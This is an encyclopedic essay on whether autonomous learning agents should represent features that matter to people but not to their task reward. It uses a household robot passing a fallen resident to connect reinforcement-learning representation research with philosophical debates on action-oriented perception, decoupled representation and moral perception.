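# Should an autonomous agent perceive what matters as well as what it needs in order to act?

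## What does it mean for a feature to matter for value but not for control?

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that takes in information about its surroundings and acts to achieve an objective without a person directing each step. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines a robot's autonomy similarly. Any such agent faces more information than it can process, so it can keep only some of it, and engineers usually keep what the agent needs for its task. No single field of research has formed around the question of whether the agent should also perceive things that matter to people but that it doesn't need for its task.

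A household robot carrying a cup to the kitchen passes the open door of a room where a thud came a moment ago and a person may have fallen. The person does not block the corridor, so the robot can bring the cup to the right counter, on time and without a spill, whether or not it notices them. If it does not notice them, it still succeeds at its task, but most people who live in the house would say it missed what mattered most.

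### How a learning agent chooses what to do

A feature of the robot's surroundings is a property that can differ from one situation to another, such as the fall, the position of the cup or the colour of the wallpaper. Whether a feature can influence the robot depends on a chain of steps. Each step has a name in reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which an agent learns how to act from a numerical score.

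The agent does not see the state of its surroundings directly. At each step it receives an observation, such as a camera frame and a stretch of sound, which may be noisy and nearly always covers only part of the surroundings. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of an image of a door, which could come from many places in a building. A thud is ambiguous in the same way, since a dropped book makes one too. The agent therefore keeps an internal record and updates it with each new observation and its own last action. This record, called its state representation, is what the agent encodes about its present situation and makes available to its decisions. When observations are large, as images are, an encoder can first compress them into a shorter list of numbers, which Murphy says can encourage the agent to focus on the relevant parts of the signal. The policy is the rule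 by which the agent chooses actions from its state representation, so a feature that does not affect that representation cannot change what the agent does.

Textbooks often assume that the observation reveals everything, and then use a single letter for the state of the world, the observation and the agent's record of it. This is harmless in many proofs, but here it would hide the problem, because a person can be on the floor without appearing in the camera image, or can appear in the image but be missing from the agent's record.

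The reward is the number that scores each step of the agent's behaviour. The robot might earn a positive reward when the cup reaches the counter, with a small deduction for every second that passes and a larger one for a spill. An agent that looked only at the next reward would be short-sighted, so it aims at the return, the sum of all rewards to come, in which later ones usually count for less:

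$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The value function gives the return, discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1, that an agent can expect from a state if it follows a certain policy from there on. The action-value function $Q(s,a)$ gives the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the policy. An agent that has the right $Q$ for the best policy only needs to pick the action with the highest $Q$ in each state. Reinforcement learning researchers call the problem of finding the best policy "control". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) explains this usage for readers who know the word in a different sense.

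### Two senses of "value"

Textbooks introduce the value function as a measure of how good it is for the agent to be in a state. Gammelli and colleagues explain in a footnote that "good" refers to expected cumulative future reward, so nothing else affects a state's value. If the reward concerns only the cup, a state with a person on the floor has the same value as an otherwise identical state with that person in an armchair.

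The people in the house use "value" differently, to mean what they care about, and they care much more about whether somebody is lying hurt in the next room than about the cup. The two senses coincide when the designer's reward tracks everything people care about in that setting. If the reward leaves something out, the value function does too. Longer training does not help, because it only makes the agent's estimate of the same incomplete quantity more accurate.

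This gap gets little attention partly because of how the field divides its work. Rawat contrasts an "inference culture", whose central task is to understand the world, with the "control culture" of reinforcement learning, whose central task is to act in it. He observes that control engineers typically take the objective as given, which leaves others to check whether it covers what people care about. Some roboticists have taken up that question. In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024) argue that a robot's representation must reflect what people care about as well as serve the task.

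### Relevant to what?

A feature is control-relevant if knowing it can change which action is best for the agent's task. One test is whether two situations that differ only in that feature have different best actions. A feature is value-relevant if it changes how good the situation is by the chosen standard, usually that of the people affected.

A feature can matter for control without mattering for value, and vice versa. The direction a cup's handle points affects how the robot should grip it, but nobody in the house cares about it. If a resident has fallen, the situation is much worse, but under a reward for cup delivery the robot's best action is still to carry on to the kitchen. A puddle in the corridor matters for both, because the robot should steer round it and a resident could slip on it.

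It is tempting to assume that a feature must at least be control-relevant if it affects the reward. It need not be. Wang, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Denoised MDPs*, describe someone who opens a curtain to let in as much sunlight as possible. The curtain responds to the person's action and affects the light. A bird resting nearby takes fright at the curtain but has no effect on the light. The weather affects the light and does not respond to the person, and a distant plane does neither. Weather makes a great difference to how much sun comes in, yet the best plan is to open the curtain whatever the weather. The arithmetic is short. Write $x$ for the curtain and $y$ for the weather, and suppose that the weather changes independently of everything the person does and simply adds its own amount to the reward. Then

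$$Q(x,y,a) = Q_x(x,a) + W(y),$$

where $W(y)$ is the expected contribution of the weather from now on. It is the same for every action, so it drops out when the agent compares them.

From this Wang and colleagues conclude that optimal control relies only on information that is both controllable and relevant to reward, and class the rest as "noise distractors". A year later, in *Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization*, Liu, Huang and colleagues disputed this conclusion, using driving as an example. Drivers can't control the weather, but good ones adjust to it. They also have to respond to other vehicles, which react in turn to what they do.

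The disagreement is narrower than it looks. Wang and colleagues themselves mention that a sailor should not ignore the wind, nor a driver the traffic lights. Their result holds only for features that evolve on their own, do not affect the controllable part of the world, and add to the reward separately. Ice on the road does not qualify because it changes the effect of braking. Liu and colleagues drop these conditions and keep every feature with a causal path to the reward. This rule is safer where features interact, but it also keeps features that change no choice, such as the weather outside the curtain. The fact that an agent cannot control a feature therefore does not show that the agent can ignore it.

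Both schemes define relevance by reward, so both would discard the fallen person. Recent work defines relevance the same way. *CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) starts from a trained world model, which predicts how the surroundings change and respond to actions. It re-encodes each video frame into four groups of numbers according to the same two distinctions, controllable or not and reward-relevant or not, and trains the reward-relevant groups by having them predict the reward. Planning with this representation raised the average score from 0.175 to 0.199 on ten familiar tasks and from 0.246 to 0.307 on six altered versions, where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 1. The gains are modest, and the scores remain far below an expert's. In a separate check that changed only the background of a scene, most of the resulting change stayed out of the reward-relevant groups,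 which suits the paper's purpose. But in a house where the reward concerns only cups, the same training gives no more reason to encode a person on the floor in those groups than to encode new wallpaper there.

### Four ways for the two to come apart

A feature can be value-relevant without being control-relevant for several reasons, which call for different responses. The four cases below are this reference's own division, not a standard one. They overlap, and a change in the robot's equipment can move a feature from one case to another.

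Sometimes the agent cannot affect the feature. Suppose the robot has no speaker or network connection, and its arms can lift a cup but not a person. It then has no way to help someone who has fallen. As with the car, the fall would still be relevant to control if the person were lying across the corridor, because the robot would have to go around them. This case therefore covers only features that the agent cannot affect and that do not change how its other actions turn out. It is also the case in which it is hardest to say why the agent should represent the feature at all, since doing so would not improve any of its decisions.

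If the same robot had a telephone link, one call would bring help, so the robot could affect the feature, but its reward omits it. The call earns nothing and takes a few seconds, so the action that maximizes reward is still to keep going. The fall is irrelevant to control only because of the reward, and it would become control-relevant if the reward included a term for the safety of residents. The bird at the curtain is the same kind of case if anyone in the house is fond of it. Liu and colleagues count a feature as controllable only when the agent's last action acts on it directly, and a call helps the person only through whoever answers. An algorithm built on that definition would therefore class the person as uncontrollable even for a robot with a telephone.

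A feature may also matter to a later decision but not to any present one. Suppose somebody tells the robot in the evening to vacuum the room with the open door. What it does should depend on whether a person was on the floor in the afternoon and whether anyone has come since. In principle the return accounts for this, because it sums over future steps, so a feature that matters to a later step of the same task is control-relevant now. In practice the sum often ends too early. If the task ends when the cup touches the counter, the evening's work belongs to a new task and contributes nothing to the old return. Discounting further reduces how far ahead the agent looks. According to Murphy, an agent that takes a step every tenth of a second with a discount factor of 0.95 looks ahead about two seconds.

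Finally, someone else could act on the feature if told. A neighbour, for example, can lift the person even though the robot cannot. If the robot can raise the alarm unprompted, telling is one of its own actions, and the problem is again that the reward gives it no credit for doing so. But the neighbour might also ask the robot whether everything is all right, or look through its log. She can then learn only what the robot had already encoded, and a representation limited to what cup delivery requires contains nothing that would help her.

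### Three ways of failing

When a robot rolls past a fallen person, an onlooker cannot tell from its behavior what went wrong inside it. Gammelli and colleagues describe autonomy as a cycle of seeing, thinking and acting. The robot turns raw sensor signals into observations, combines these over time into an estimate of its situation, uses that estimate to make decisions, and carries them out. Newer systems trained end to end blur the boundaries between these functions, but, as they note, the robot must still perform each one. Information about the fall can be lost at different points in this cycle.

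The robot's sensors may never register the feature, because the camera is pointing at the cup or the door is half shut, and later processing can't recover what they missed. Better hardware is one remedy. Another is for the robot to look, since its actions affect what it observes next. But a policy trained only on cup delivery gets no reward for turning the camera towards a thud, so what appears to be a sensor fault can result from the reward.

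In other cases the camera captures the person but the representation discards them. Some research aims for this. *CF-JEPA* (2026) describes a world model, trained without any reward, that splits the state into a part that responds to the agent's actions and a part that does not, and uses only the responsive part for control. In the ideal case, the responsive part captures what control needs and "rejects all other information". A person whom the robot's motors do not move would therefore be left out of it. A robot can also record information and then lose it. In *Situation Perception*, a position paper without experiments, Yuan and Chua (2026) distinguish a memory failure, which leaves the agent unable to keep track of things across gaps, from a failure to work out the present situation. A robot with the first fault might encode the person correctly while the doorway is in view but have no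 trace of them by the time it reaches the kitchen.

The robot may also represent the fall without the fall affecting what it does. The design of Jha and colleagues allows this. Their four groups must together reconstruct the encoding of the whole frame, so the groups unrelated to reward can still encode a person on the floor. But the planner ranks possible courses of action by predicted reward alone. If the reward has never depended on the person, an accurate prediction of it won't either.

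A robot can develop either of the last two faults under the same reward, depending on how its designers train it. Wang and colleagues point out that a model trained to reconstruct its observations necessarily holds all kinds of information, whether or not it is relevant to reward, whereas a method that merges states with the same expected return and the same dynamics drops information that is irrelevant to reward. The difference matters when designers try to repair the robot by adding residents' safety to its reward. If the state representation already includes the fall, the policy can learn to respond to it. If the encoder has dropped the fall and stays fixed, the policy cannot detect what the new reward depends on, and the designers will also have to retrain the encoder on recordings in which the camera was pointing into the room.

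## Is perception for guiding action or for describing the world?

An encoder that discards information about the fallen person is faulty if perception exists to describe what is there, but not if it exists to guide movement and the robot is only carrying a cup. Philosophers and psychologists were arguing about the purpose of perception, mostly in people and animals, long before anyone built a household robot.

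George Berkeley took the practical side in 1709, writing that sight teaches us to regulate our actions so that we get what keeps our bodies well and avoid what harms them. The nineteenth-century physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz denied that it makes sense to speak of any truth in perception other than "practical truth" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action-based Theories of Perception*, 2015). David Marr, whose computational theory of vision appeared in 1982, held instead that vision, when it works properly, delivers "a true description of what is there" (quoted in Springle's *Perception, Representation, Realism and Function*, 2019).

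### Seeing what one can do

The best-known term on the practical side is "affordance", which the psychologist James Gibson coined for something that the surroundings offer a particular animal, for good or ill. A flat, rigid surface at an adult's knee height affords sitting to the adult but not to a toddler. Gibson thought that animals pick up affordances directly from patterns in the light that reaches them, without first building an inner description of the scene. For instance, when someone walks forward, the flow of the image across the retina contains information about where they are heading.

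Affordances depend on what the perceiver can do. The cup affords grasping to the robot, and the corridor affords rolling. The person on the floor affords lifting to a strong neighbour but not to a robot with weak arms. Because an affordance can be good or bad for the animal, perceiving one comes close to perceiving value, but only value for the perceiver. A robot that perceived only its own affordances would have no reason to pick out the person unless the person was in its way or the robot could call for help.

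Kathleen Akins made a more radical case in *Of Sensory Systems and the 'Aboutness' of Mental States* (1996). She used temperature sensing to challenge what she calls the traditional view, that the senses are like measuring instruments. Human skin, unlike a good thermometer, doesn't respond to the same temperature in the same way everywhere. It has separate receptors for warmth and cold, along with pain receptors for the extremes, and the mix varies from place to place. Spurrett (2015), in *The Natural History of Desire*, repeats her figures for the face, which are about eight cold receptors to each warm one on the nose and four to one on the cheeks and chin. The same cold air therefore produces different signals from neighbouring patches of skin.

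Single receptors are poor thermometers too. In *Closing the Representational Gap*, a student essay reviewing Akins's evidence, Parchment (2016) notes that a cold receptor can fire at similar rates near the bottom and near the top of its range, so the firing rate alone does not identify the temperature. Recent exposure also affects how warm something feels. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in the same lukewarm basin, the hand that was in the cold feels warmer.

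All this makes better sense as a way of protecting the body. Rapid changes of temperature are dangerous whatever the starting temperature, and the head needs a quicker defence against cold than the feet do. Akins calls such senses "narcissistic" because their signals depend on how a stimulus affects the organism. She distinguishes encoding what an animal needs to get around from conceiving of a world of objects and places, and argues that success at the first does not explain how anyone does the second.

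It is unclear how far the argument extends. A brain that combined signals from several kinds of receptor might estimate the outside temperature better than it could from any one kind. Parchment tries to extend the case to vision with findings such as that better softball batters see the ball as larger, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists critics as well as defenders of the idea that people's abilities and goals change how they see the space around them. Akins's evidence does show that a sense can be useful without being accurate, and the same is true of a machine's sensors. A contact switch that trips sooner when the gripper's motor is hot would protect the motor but be useless for weighing cups.

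Nanay (2013), in *Between Perception and Action*, keeps Gibson's stress on action but drops his hostility to inner representations. Nanay points out that to pick up a cup, a person has to represent its location to know which way to reach, its size to open her hand by the right amount, and its weight to use the right force. He calls the properties that an agent must represent in order to perform an action "action-properties", and the perceptual states that attribute them "pragmatic representations". These states are usually unconscious, and they can be wrong, as when someone lifts an empty jug that she took to be full. A pragmatic representation therefore describes the cup, but only in the respects that matter for picking it up.

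Action-properties are narrower than control-relevant features, since they concern how to carry out an action rather than which action to choose. For someone carrying a cup, the injury of a person in the next room is not an action-property. But Nanay does not claim that all perception represents action-properties. Someone who sits on a bench and admires a landscape, with no urge to do anything, is perceiving too. He also describes "vicarious perception", which is representing an object in a way relevant to somebody else's action, and he treats it as a first step away from representations that serve only the perceiver's own next action. In this sense, a robot too weak to lift anyone could still perceive which side of the fallen person has room for a neighbour to kneel.

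### What constancy shows

Tyler Burge's *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) makes the most developed case that perception is for describing the world, and a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews sets out its argument in detail. An amoeba and a person are both sensitive to light, and one can trace an anatomical continuum between them, but Burge holds that they differ in kind. The amoeba registers a stimulus, meaning that its internal state varies with the light, and a biologist can explain what it does without asking whether that state is accurate. To perceive is to represent a particular thing as having some property, which the perceiver can get wrong. Burge distinguishes perception from registration by perceptual constancy, the capacity to represent a thing or property as the same even when the stimulation it causes at the sense organs varies greatly.

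Size constancy is the easiest to work through. A cup of height $h$ at distance $d$ fills a visual angle $\theta$, and geometry relates the three:

$$h = 2d\,\tan(\theta/2)$$

A cup 10 centimetres tall fills about 5.7 degrees of the visual field at one metre and 2.9 degrees at two. The angle alone cannot determine the cup's size, because a 5-centimetre cup at one metre also fills 2.9 degrees. Burge calls this the underdetermination problem, meaning that many possible causes are compatible with the same stimulation. A visual system can narrow them down with information about distance, such as how far the two eyes turn inwards to fixate the cup, or how quickly the cup shifts across the view as the observer moves. With the right distance, the formula relating size to angle and distance gives 10 centimetres in both positions. If the system takes a cup that is two metres away to be at 1.5 metres,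 it arrives at 7.5 centimetres. It is then wrong about the cup, even though the eye registered the angle correctly. Burge adds that the system need not represent the formula, just as the solar system does not represent Kepler's laws. He traces this style of explanation back to Helmholtz, whom the action-based tradition also claims.

Burge treats accuracy and usefulness as different standards. Suppose an animal's predator detector goes off too often. Each false alarm is an error, but the alarms may still help the animal survive if they also make it stronger and more agile. Philosophers who accept teleosemantics, which explains what a state represents by its biological function, do not separate the two standards in this way. In David Papineau's *Teleosemantics*, guiding behaviour and describing the world are a single function. On his account, a representation is a state whose function is to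 guide behaviour in ways that suit certain conditions, and it is true when those conditions hold. A vervet monkey's leopard call prompts behaviour that suits the presence of a leopard, so the call is true if there is one.

Springle agrees with Burge that accuracy and usefulness don't always go together, so she asks what evidence shows that perceptual systems have the function of being accurate. She doubts that constancies show it. Engineers have built cameras that follow a suspect through a crowd without identifying what they are following, so a visual system can control action without much description. She also cites experiments in which people's answers about size depend on the question. People often give less than a distant object's real size when asked how big it looks, but give the real size or overshoot when asked how big it really is. Granrud found that children learn between the ages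 of five and ten to reason about the effects of distance, and that children who had not yet shown this ability gave the same answer to both questions. He concluded that size constancy at far distances comes from judgement, not perception.

Burge counts frogs as perceivers, and they are unlikely to use judgement to supply what their perception leaves out. But Karen Neander surveyed research on frogs and toads and found that neuroscientists discuss whether a frog's response is appropriate, and rarely what its neurons represent or when they misrepresent it. Springle takes constancies to be capacities to respond robustly to the same thing as stimulation changes.

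The size experiments are evidence against the view that vision delivers exact physical measurements. They are weaker evidence against the view that vision represents size roughly, because an underestimate of size is still an estimate of size. What neuroscientists choose to write about frogs is at best indirect evidence. Springle's general challenge is harder to answer. A robot could pass a test of size constancy, opening its gripper by the same amount for the same cup at any distance, with a controller that converts visual angle and distance directly into a grip width. An engineer could read the value of 10 centimetres as a description of the cup or as an instruction to the gripper, and the robot's constancy would not show which reading is correct.

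Even if Burge is right, his standard would not ensure that the robot represents the fallen person. He thinks that scientists can work out what a perceptual state represents partly by asking what matters for the animal's basic functions, such as eating, navigating, mating and fleeing danger. He also limits perception proper to a short list of attributes, including shape, brightness and colour, so representing a teacup as a teacup takes capacities beyond the perceptual system. A robot that met his standard perfectly might represent a long, low shape behind the door but not a person or an injury. Because the standard tests only the accuracy of what an agent does represent, it doesn't settle what the agent ought to represent.

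### From one cue and one response to general use

Kim Sterelny's *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003) is more directly relevant to what gets represented, because Sterelny asks when an animal benefits from internal states that serve more than one purpose. Spurrett goes through the account step by step.

The simplest arrangement is a detection system, which links one cue to one response. When hair cells on a cockroach detect a gust of air, the cockroach runs. Few real animals may be this simple, but the idealization helps show the strengths and weaknesses of such a system. It takes few resources to build and run, and it works well in what Sterelny calls a transparent environment, where cues correspond simply and reliably to the things that matter to the animal. But it is also easy to exploit. Some predators imitate the flashes fireflies use to find mates, and eat the fireflies that come.

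An environment is translucent if the things that matter to an animal correspond only in complicated ways to the cues it can detect, and hostile if other creatures complicate that correspondence to their own advantage. Selection can then favour robust tracking, in which an animal combines several cues to track one thing. To tell their own eggs from a cuckoo's, reed warblers use an egg's size, colour and shape, when it appeared, and whether a cuckoo has recently been near the nest. The warbler still uses all these cues for a single decision, whether to reject the egg.

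The last step is what Sterelny calls response breadth. An animal that has noticed a predator might flee, approach or carry on more watchfully, depending partly on its own condition. Robust tracking and response breadth together make a decoupled representation, an internal state that tracks something in the world without having the function of controlling any particular behaviour. Sterelny regards such states, at least in humans, as close to beliefs. Outside transparent environments, selection can favour them, but only where the benefits of better control outweigh its drawbacks and the means to build it are available. *The Evolution of Representational Decision Making* adds another benefit. A creature that works out its response from a representation can manage with a much smaller table of responses than a purely reflexive one, which often needs many separate entries linking different perceptual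 states to the same behaviour.

A household robot could stop at any of these points. With a detection system, it would sound an alarm at every thud, even a dropped book. With robust tracking, it would combine the thud with a shape on the floor and the absence of footsteps, and so raise fewer false alarms, but it would still only sound the alarm. With a decoupled representation of a person lying in that room, the same state could lead it to call for help, put off the vacuuming or answer a neighbour's question. The number of cues and the number of behaviours can also vary separately. *Decoupled Representation* (2005), a philosophy blog post, points out that many cues may still serve one behaviour. A single cue could in principle support many behaviours.

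Some philosophers think that a state must be decoupled to count as a representation. In *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, Ward (2026) defends a version of this view for states that direct behaviour, which she counts as representations only if they can bring about an outcome through different behaviours. Ganson's *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* opposes a related requirement, that a representation be independent of any specific stimulus. A predator with an inborn aversion to brightly coloured frogs avoids poison only as long as bright colour predicts poison, so the information in its visual state explains why the aversion succeeds. If Ganson is right, even the thud alarm may represent a fall, though it still wouldn't help the neighbour who asks what happened that afternoon.

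### How much does decoupling require?

Papineau (2004), in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, doubts that a representation should count as decoupled because it can lead to many responses. A vervet monkey that recognizes a martial eagle may hide, get ready to fight or merely become more alert. This looks like one representation with several uses, but the monkey may be registering eagles at different distances as different things, each with a fixed response. Sterelny replies that the representation of the eagle as such still has no single response. Papineau would rather call a representation decoupled if it leads to different behaviour when the animal wants different things. For example, an animal may go to a fruit tree for shade when it is hot and climb it when it is hungry, though the tree looks the same both times.

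He warns against assuming that animals generally work like this. An animal might respond to a tree's shadow when hot and to its fruit when hungry, without a single representation of the tree that it uses for both. Frogs seem to work this way. They use different visual information to catch prey, avoid obstacles and escape threats, and damage to the visual system can disrupt one of these abilities while leaving the others intact. Learning does not guarantee decoupling either. A rat that has merely associated a bell with pressing a lever will press whenever the bell rings. If it has instead learned that pressing brings food, it will press only when hungry, and the same bell could lead it to pull a chain for water when thirsty.

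Papineau's definition is awkward for a robot with one fixed reward, because such a robot in effect has a single motivation, and so none of its internal states counts as decoupled, however many movements they influence. It could use one channel for gripping and another for obstacles, as a frog might, and still deliver every cup. To find out whether it encodes the fall in a form that serves other purposes, its designers would have to give it another goal, such as checking on residents, and see whether the existing encoding helps. Some theorists claim to have proved the stronger result that an agent able to pursue many goals well must have learned a model of its world.

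In *The decoupled representation theory of the evolution of cognition*, Christensen (2010) objects that decoupled representation, as Sterelny defines it, does not capture what is belief-like about beliefs, and that nearly all multicellular animals have it. Sterelny had conjectured that it might have emerged only when great apes began to keep track of one another's minds. Walmsley (2022) defends Sterelny against this objection and against the opposite complaint, by Akins and a co-author, that Sterelny's simplest control system cannot explain much of even the most basic behaviour. He argues that the account needs no major revision, although he grants that the line between input and output is sometimes less distinct than Sterelny suggests. If Christensen is right, decoupled representation requires little, and a robot could have it without having anything like a belief that someone is hurt.

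Spurrett agrees with Sterelny about belief but disagrees with him about desire. Sterelny thinks most animals manage without representing what they want. He argues that the parts of one body gain nothing by deceiving each other, so hunger and thirst are trustworthy signals, and a built-in ranking of drives can decide between them. Spurrett replies that signals can be ambiguous without any deception. Artificial sweeteners set off receptors for digestible sugar, and the response of salt receptors depends partly on how much sodium is already in the body. Even perfect signals would not be enough for choosing an action, because a thirsty animal can drink or eat moist food, and each option has its own drawbacks and dangers. Spurrett concludes that an animal with many possible responses benefits from a general sensitivity to the returns from different actions.

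This is close to the return that a learning agent maximizes. If that return depends only on cups and spills, representing the fall will not change what the agent does, even if the representation is decoupled from any particular action.

### Present use, later use and no use

Decoupling lets an agent represent things it has no current use for. An animal that is neither hot nor hungry can still recognize the fruit tree, and the robot can represent the person on the floor while its only task is to carry a cup. To keep that information until the evening, the agent also needs what Peter Gärdenfors calls detached representations, which stand for things that are neither present nor the cause of some recent trigger. Ganson distinguishes these from decoupled representations. A robot that forgets the person before it reaches the kitchen may have a decoupled representation of the person, but it lacks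 a detached one.

The case for decoupling still depends on use. Selection favours general-purpose states because they eventually improve enough decisions to outweigh the resources they take. An animal can benefit from a state that it leaves unused for a long time, but not from one that it can never use. The same reasoning applies to an encoder trained on many tasks. It supports representing the afternoon's fall if the robot will later have to vacuum that room, or if its tasks include answering questions like the neighbour's. It does not support representing the fall in a robot that can neither help nor tell anyone, and whose other choices the fall will never affect.

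Such a robot might still represent the fall as a by-product. Once an agent encodes shapes and positions in a form that many goals can use, it will also encode some that no goal uses, as people do when they look at a landscape. How much it represents this way depends on what the useful features happen to reveal. Because the robot has to avoid obstacles, it may well encode a long shape on the floor, but it doesn't need to encode whether the shape is breathing in order to avoid it.

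The dispute between Burge and the teleosemanticists has practical consequences for that last feature. If the teleosemanticists are right that a state represents only what it has the function of guiding behaviour towards, then a state without such a function would not represent the person's breathing, however closely it tracked it. On Burge's view, accuracy is a separate standard from usefulness, so a representation can be correct without ever being useful, but this gives no one a reason to build one. Designers who want this robot to register that the person has stopped breathing will have to train it specifically to do so, because its tasks will never require it.

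## Can value itself be perceived?

If the designers train the robot to register that the person on the floor has stopped breathing, it will represent a fact that people care about, but it might not represent that this fact is bad. People seem to take in both at once. Someone who finds a friend unconscious seems to recognize that something is wrong without having to work it out from the closed eyes and still chest. Philosophers disagree about whether people perceive the badness in such cases or add it to what they perceive.

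In evaluative perception, an experience represents something as good, bad, cruel, graceful or otherwise having value, and is accurate only if the thing does have that value. In their introduction to the essay collection *Evaluative Perception*, Bergqvist and Cowan distinguish this from two less controversial things. One is seeing something bad without seeing its badness, as a dog might watch a theft. The other is seeing a thing's ordinary features and judging from them that it is bad.

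### Perceiving a wrong through what makes it wrong

In *Moral Perception Defended*, Audi (2015) argues that we perceive an act's wrongness, which has no colour or shape, by perceiving what makes the act wrong, for instance that it is a lie or a stabbing. He compares this with recognizing a friend in an airport. Her shape and colouring cause the recognition, but we recognize the friend herself. Similarly, we see that someone is furious by seeing the red face and hearing the shouting. Anger causes its signs, whereas the features we see in a wrong act are what make it wrong. Audi thinks this difference doesn't undermine his view, because we can know a thing by causes that guarantee it as well as by effects that indicate it.

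Moral perception also needs a response in the perceiver. Suppose an observer sees an aid worker hand a large box of food to a small family and smaller boxes to the larger families in the queue. On Audi's account, if she has some moral sensibility, she has a sense of injustice that forms a single experience with the sight of the boxes and the families. It disposes her to believe, without reasoning from premises, that the distribution is wrong because of how it treats the families. She may not need the concept of injustice. Audi suggests that a small child who sees a babysitter slap her sibling could be upset in a way that she would not be if the sibling cried the same tears over a stubbed toe.

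Jonathan Dancy objected that adding outrage to the sight of a stabbing doesn't give the sight moral content. Audi answered that the feeling is integrated with the sight and reflects the connection between the wrong and what makes it wrong. This clarifies his claim, but it doesn't provide a way to tell an integrated feeling from one that occurs at the same time.

Some of Audi's examples resemble that of the fallen person, in that nobody has done anything wrong but somebody needs help. An onlooker can perceive an obligation to help on seeing a child bleeding. The same can happen when a forest fire approaches the child, or when someone lights a cigarette beside the haystack where the child is playing, but these cases take more understanding of what might happen next. A thud behind a door is at least as remote from the harm it may indicate as the fire or the cigarette is. Audi also discusses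 the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a priest and a Levite see a wounded man and walk past. He says they either lacked moral perception or had it and acted on contrary motives. Someone watching the robot faces the same uncertainty about which explanation applies.

Paul Noordhof defends evaluative perception by a different route in *Evaluative Perception as Response Dependent Representation* (2018). He begins with people who sort chicks by sex and with listeners who understand speech. Neither group is conscious of the precise cues it relies on, so he concludes that perceptual experience includes more than sensory properties. In his view, however, a subject can represent value only by responding in certain ways. He applies this idea to pain and then, in outline, to moral properties. The theory is meant to explain why a single concept covers all the varied features that make things good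 or bad, a problem noted in Matey's review of the collection, *Evaluative Perception* (2019). If Noordhof is right, then to perceive that a fall is bad, a robot would need not just better cameras but also some state that plays the part of the response.

### A judgement too quick to notice

In *Doubts about Moral Perception*, Pekka Väyrynen (2017) accepts that people have moral experiences and that these can feel immediate, but he denies that the perceptual part of such an experience represents anything moral. He uses Gilbert Harman's example of someone who rounds a corner and sees a group of youths set fire to a cat. Two observers, Norma and Alex, see the same things and attend to the same places. Norma is revolted, and the act strikes her as bad. Alex has a disorder that prevents him from feeling empathy. He can tell from the cat's behaviour that it is suffering, and he knows the relevant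 moral rules, but he has to figure out that the act is bad.

Norma's and Alex's experiences feel different although the sights and sounds are the same. Defenders of moral perception can argue that one explanation is that Norma's perceptual experience represents badness while Alex's does not. Philosophers argue in the same way that perception represents less controversial properties, such as being a pine tree, since pines come to look different to someone who has learned to recognize them.

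In Väyrynen's rival explanation, Norma sees the petrol, the flames and the animal's distress. These engage moral beliefs she already holds, such as that causing needless suffering is wrong, and the emotional dispositions those beliefs helped to shape. She then moves to the thought that the act is bad, through inference or pattern recognition, so habitually that she doesn't notice any step. Revulsion accompanies the thought, and it all seems like a single experience. Alex reaches the thought in a similar way, but slowly and without the revulsion. Väyrynen can therefore explain the difference between them without supposing that Norma sees badness.

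A trained physicist makes the same kind of transition when she looks at a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and says she sees a proton go by. Her response is immediate and reliable, but it doesn't follow that protons figure in her visual experience. Väyrynen adds a real case of two wine experts. One says he can taste that a wine is fine, while the other says he tastes various qualities and classifies the wine on that basis. They seem to have the same skill, but one uses it faster.

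He also points out that people respond in the same way to things they do not perceive. A child's poverty can strike people as bad whether they see it in the street, see it in a photograph or imagine it, and an assault can strike them as bad when someone only tells them about it. A single ability that handles all these cases would explain more than a special perceptual ability, which would need other abilities to handle the cases without perception.

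Some moral appearances may persist against a person's beliefs, much as one line in the Müller-Lyer illusion still looks longer after she has measured both. One might take this as evidence that they are perceptual, but Väyrynen argues that his explanation also predicts it, because emotions can persist against beliefs too. He adds that people check the two kinds of appearance differently. They test a visual illusion by looking again or measuring. When an act seems wrong but they have doubts, they usually imagine it from another point of view or look for a relevant fact they missed, which is how they would check a line of thought.

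This is the best evidence in the exchange, though it comes from reflection on familiar cases and not from experiments. It also counts less against Audi than it may seem to. Väyrynen notes that Audi holds only that we perceive moral properties by perceiving their grounds, and doesn't endorse the thesis under attack, that these properties figure in the content of perceptual experience. Matey thinks that some of these disagreements may be about words, since they depend on how one separates perception from other mental states.

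### Does knowledge of value depend on the answer?

Michael Milona argues in *On the Epistemological Significance of Value Perception* that people who study knowledge of value need not settle whether value can be perceived. Someone who vividly imagines the burning cat and responds with feeling can have much the same justification for thinking the act wrong as someone who sees it. If imagination can provide this justification without the senses, it makes little difference whether sensory experience also has evaluative content. Milona adds that any such content most plausibly comes from capacities that are not literally perceptual, including the one people use to reflect on imagined cases. He makes an exception for the view that emotions and desires are themselves perception-like experiences of value, and he thinks that view may matter a great deal.

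Väyrynen makes the related argument that if a person's moral beliefs shape what she perceives, those perceptions can't independently support the beliefs. He applies the principle "garbage in, garbage out", so a perception shaped by an unjustified belief justifies nothing. David Faraci, in *A Hard Look at Moral Perception* (2014), similarly says that vindicating moral perception is only part of the task, and doubts that anyone will complete the rest.

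Perceiving real cases could still matter because judgements about actual events may play a part in moral thinking that judgements about hypothetical cases do not. Sarah McGrath argues for this in an essay described by Bergqvist and Cowan, on the grounds that hypothetical judgements are implicitly general. We also need perception or a report to learn what has actually happened. Someone who imagines a fall can know that it would be bad, but not that one has happened in the next room.

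### What stands out

Two people can see the same things, hold the same values and still differ in what they notice. A couple looking for their keys might both walk past an open door and, for a second, have in view a person who has fallen. One stops. The other keeps walking and, when asked about it later, remembers a shape on the floor and is horrified. They would agree at once about how bad the fall was, but to one of them the person did not stand out from the furniture.

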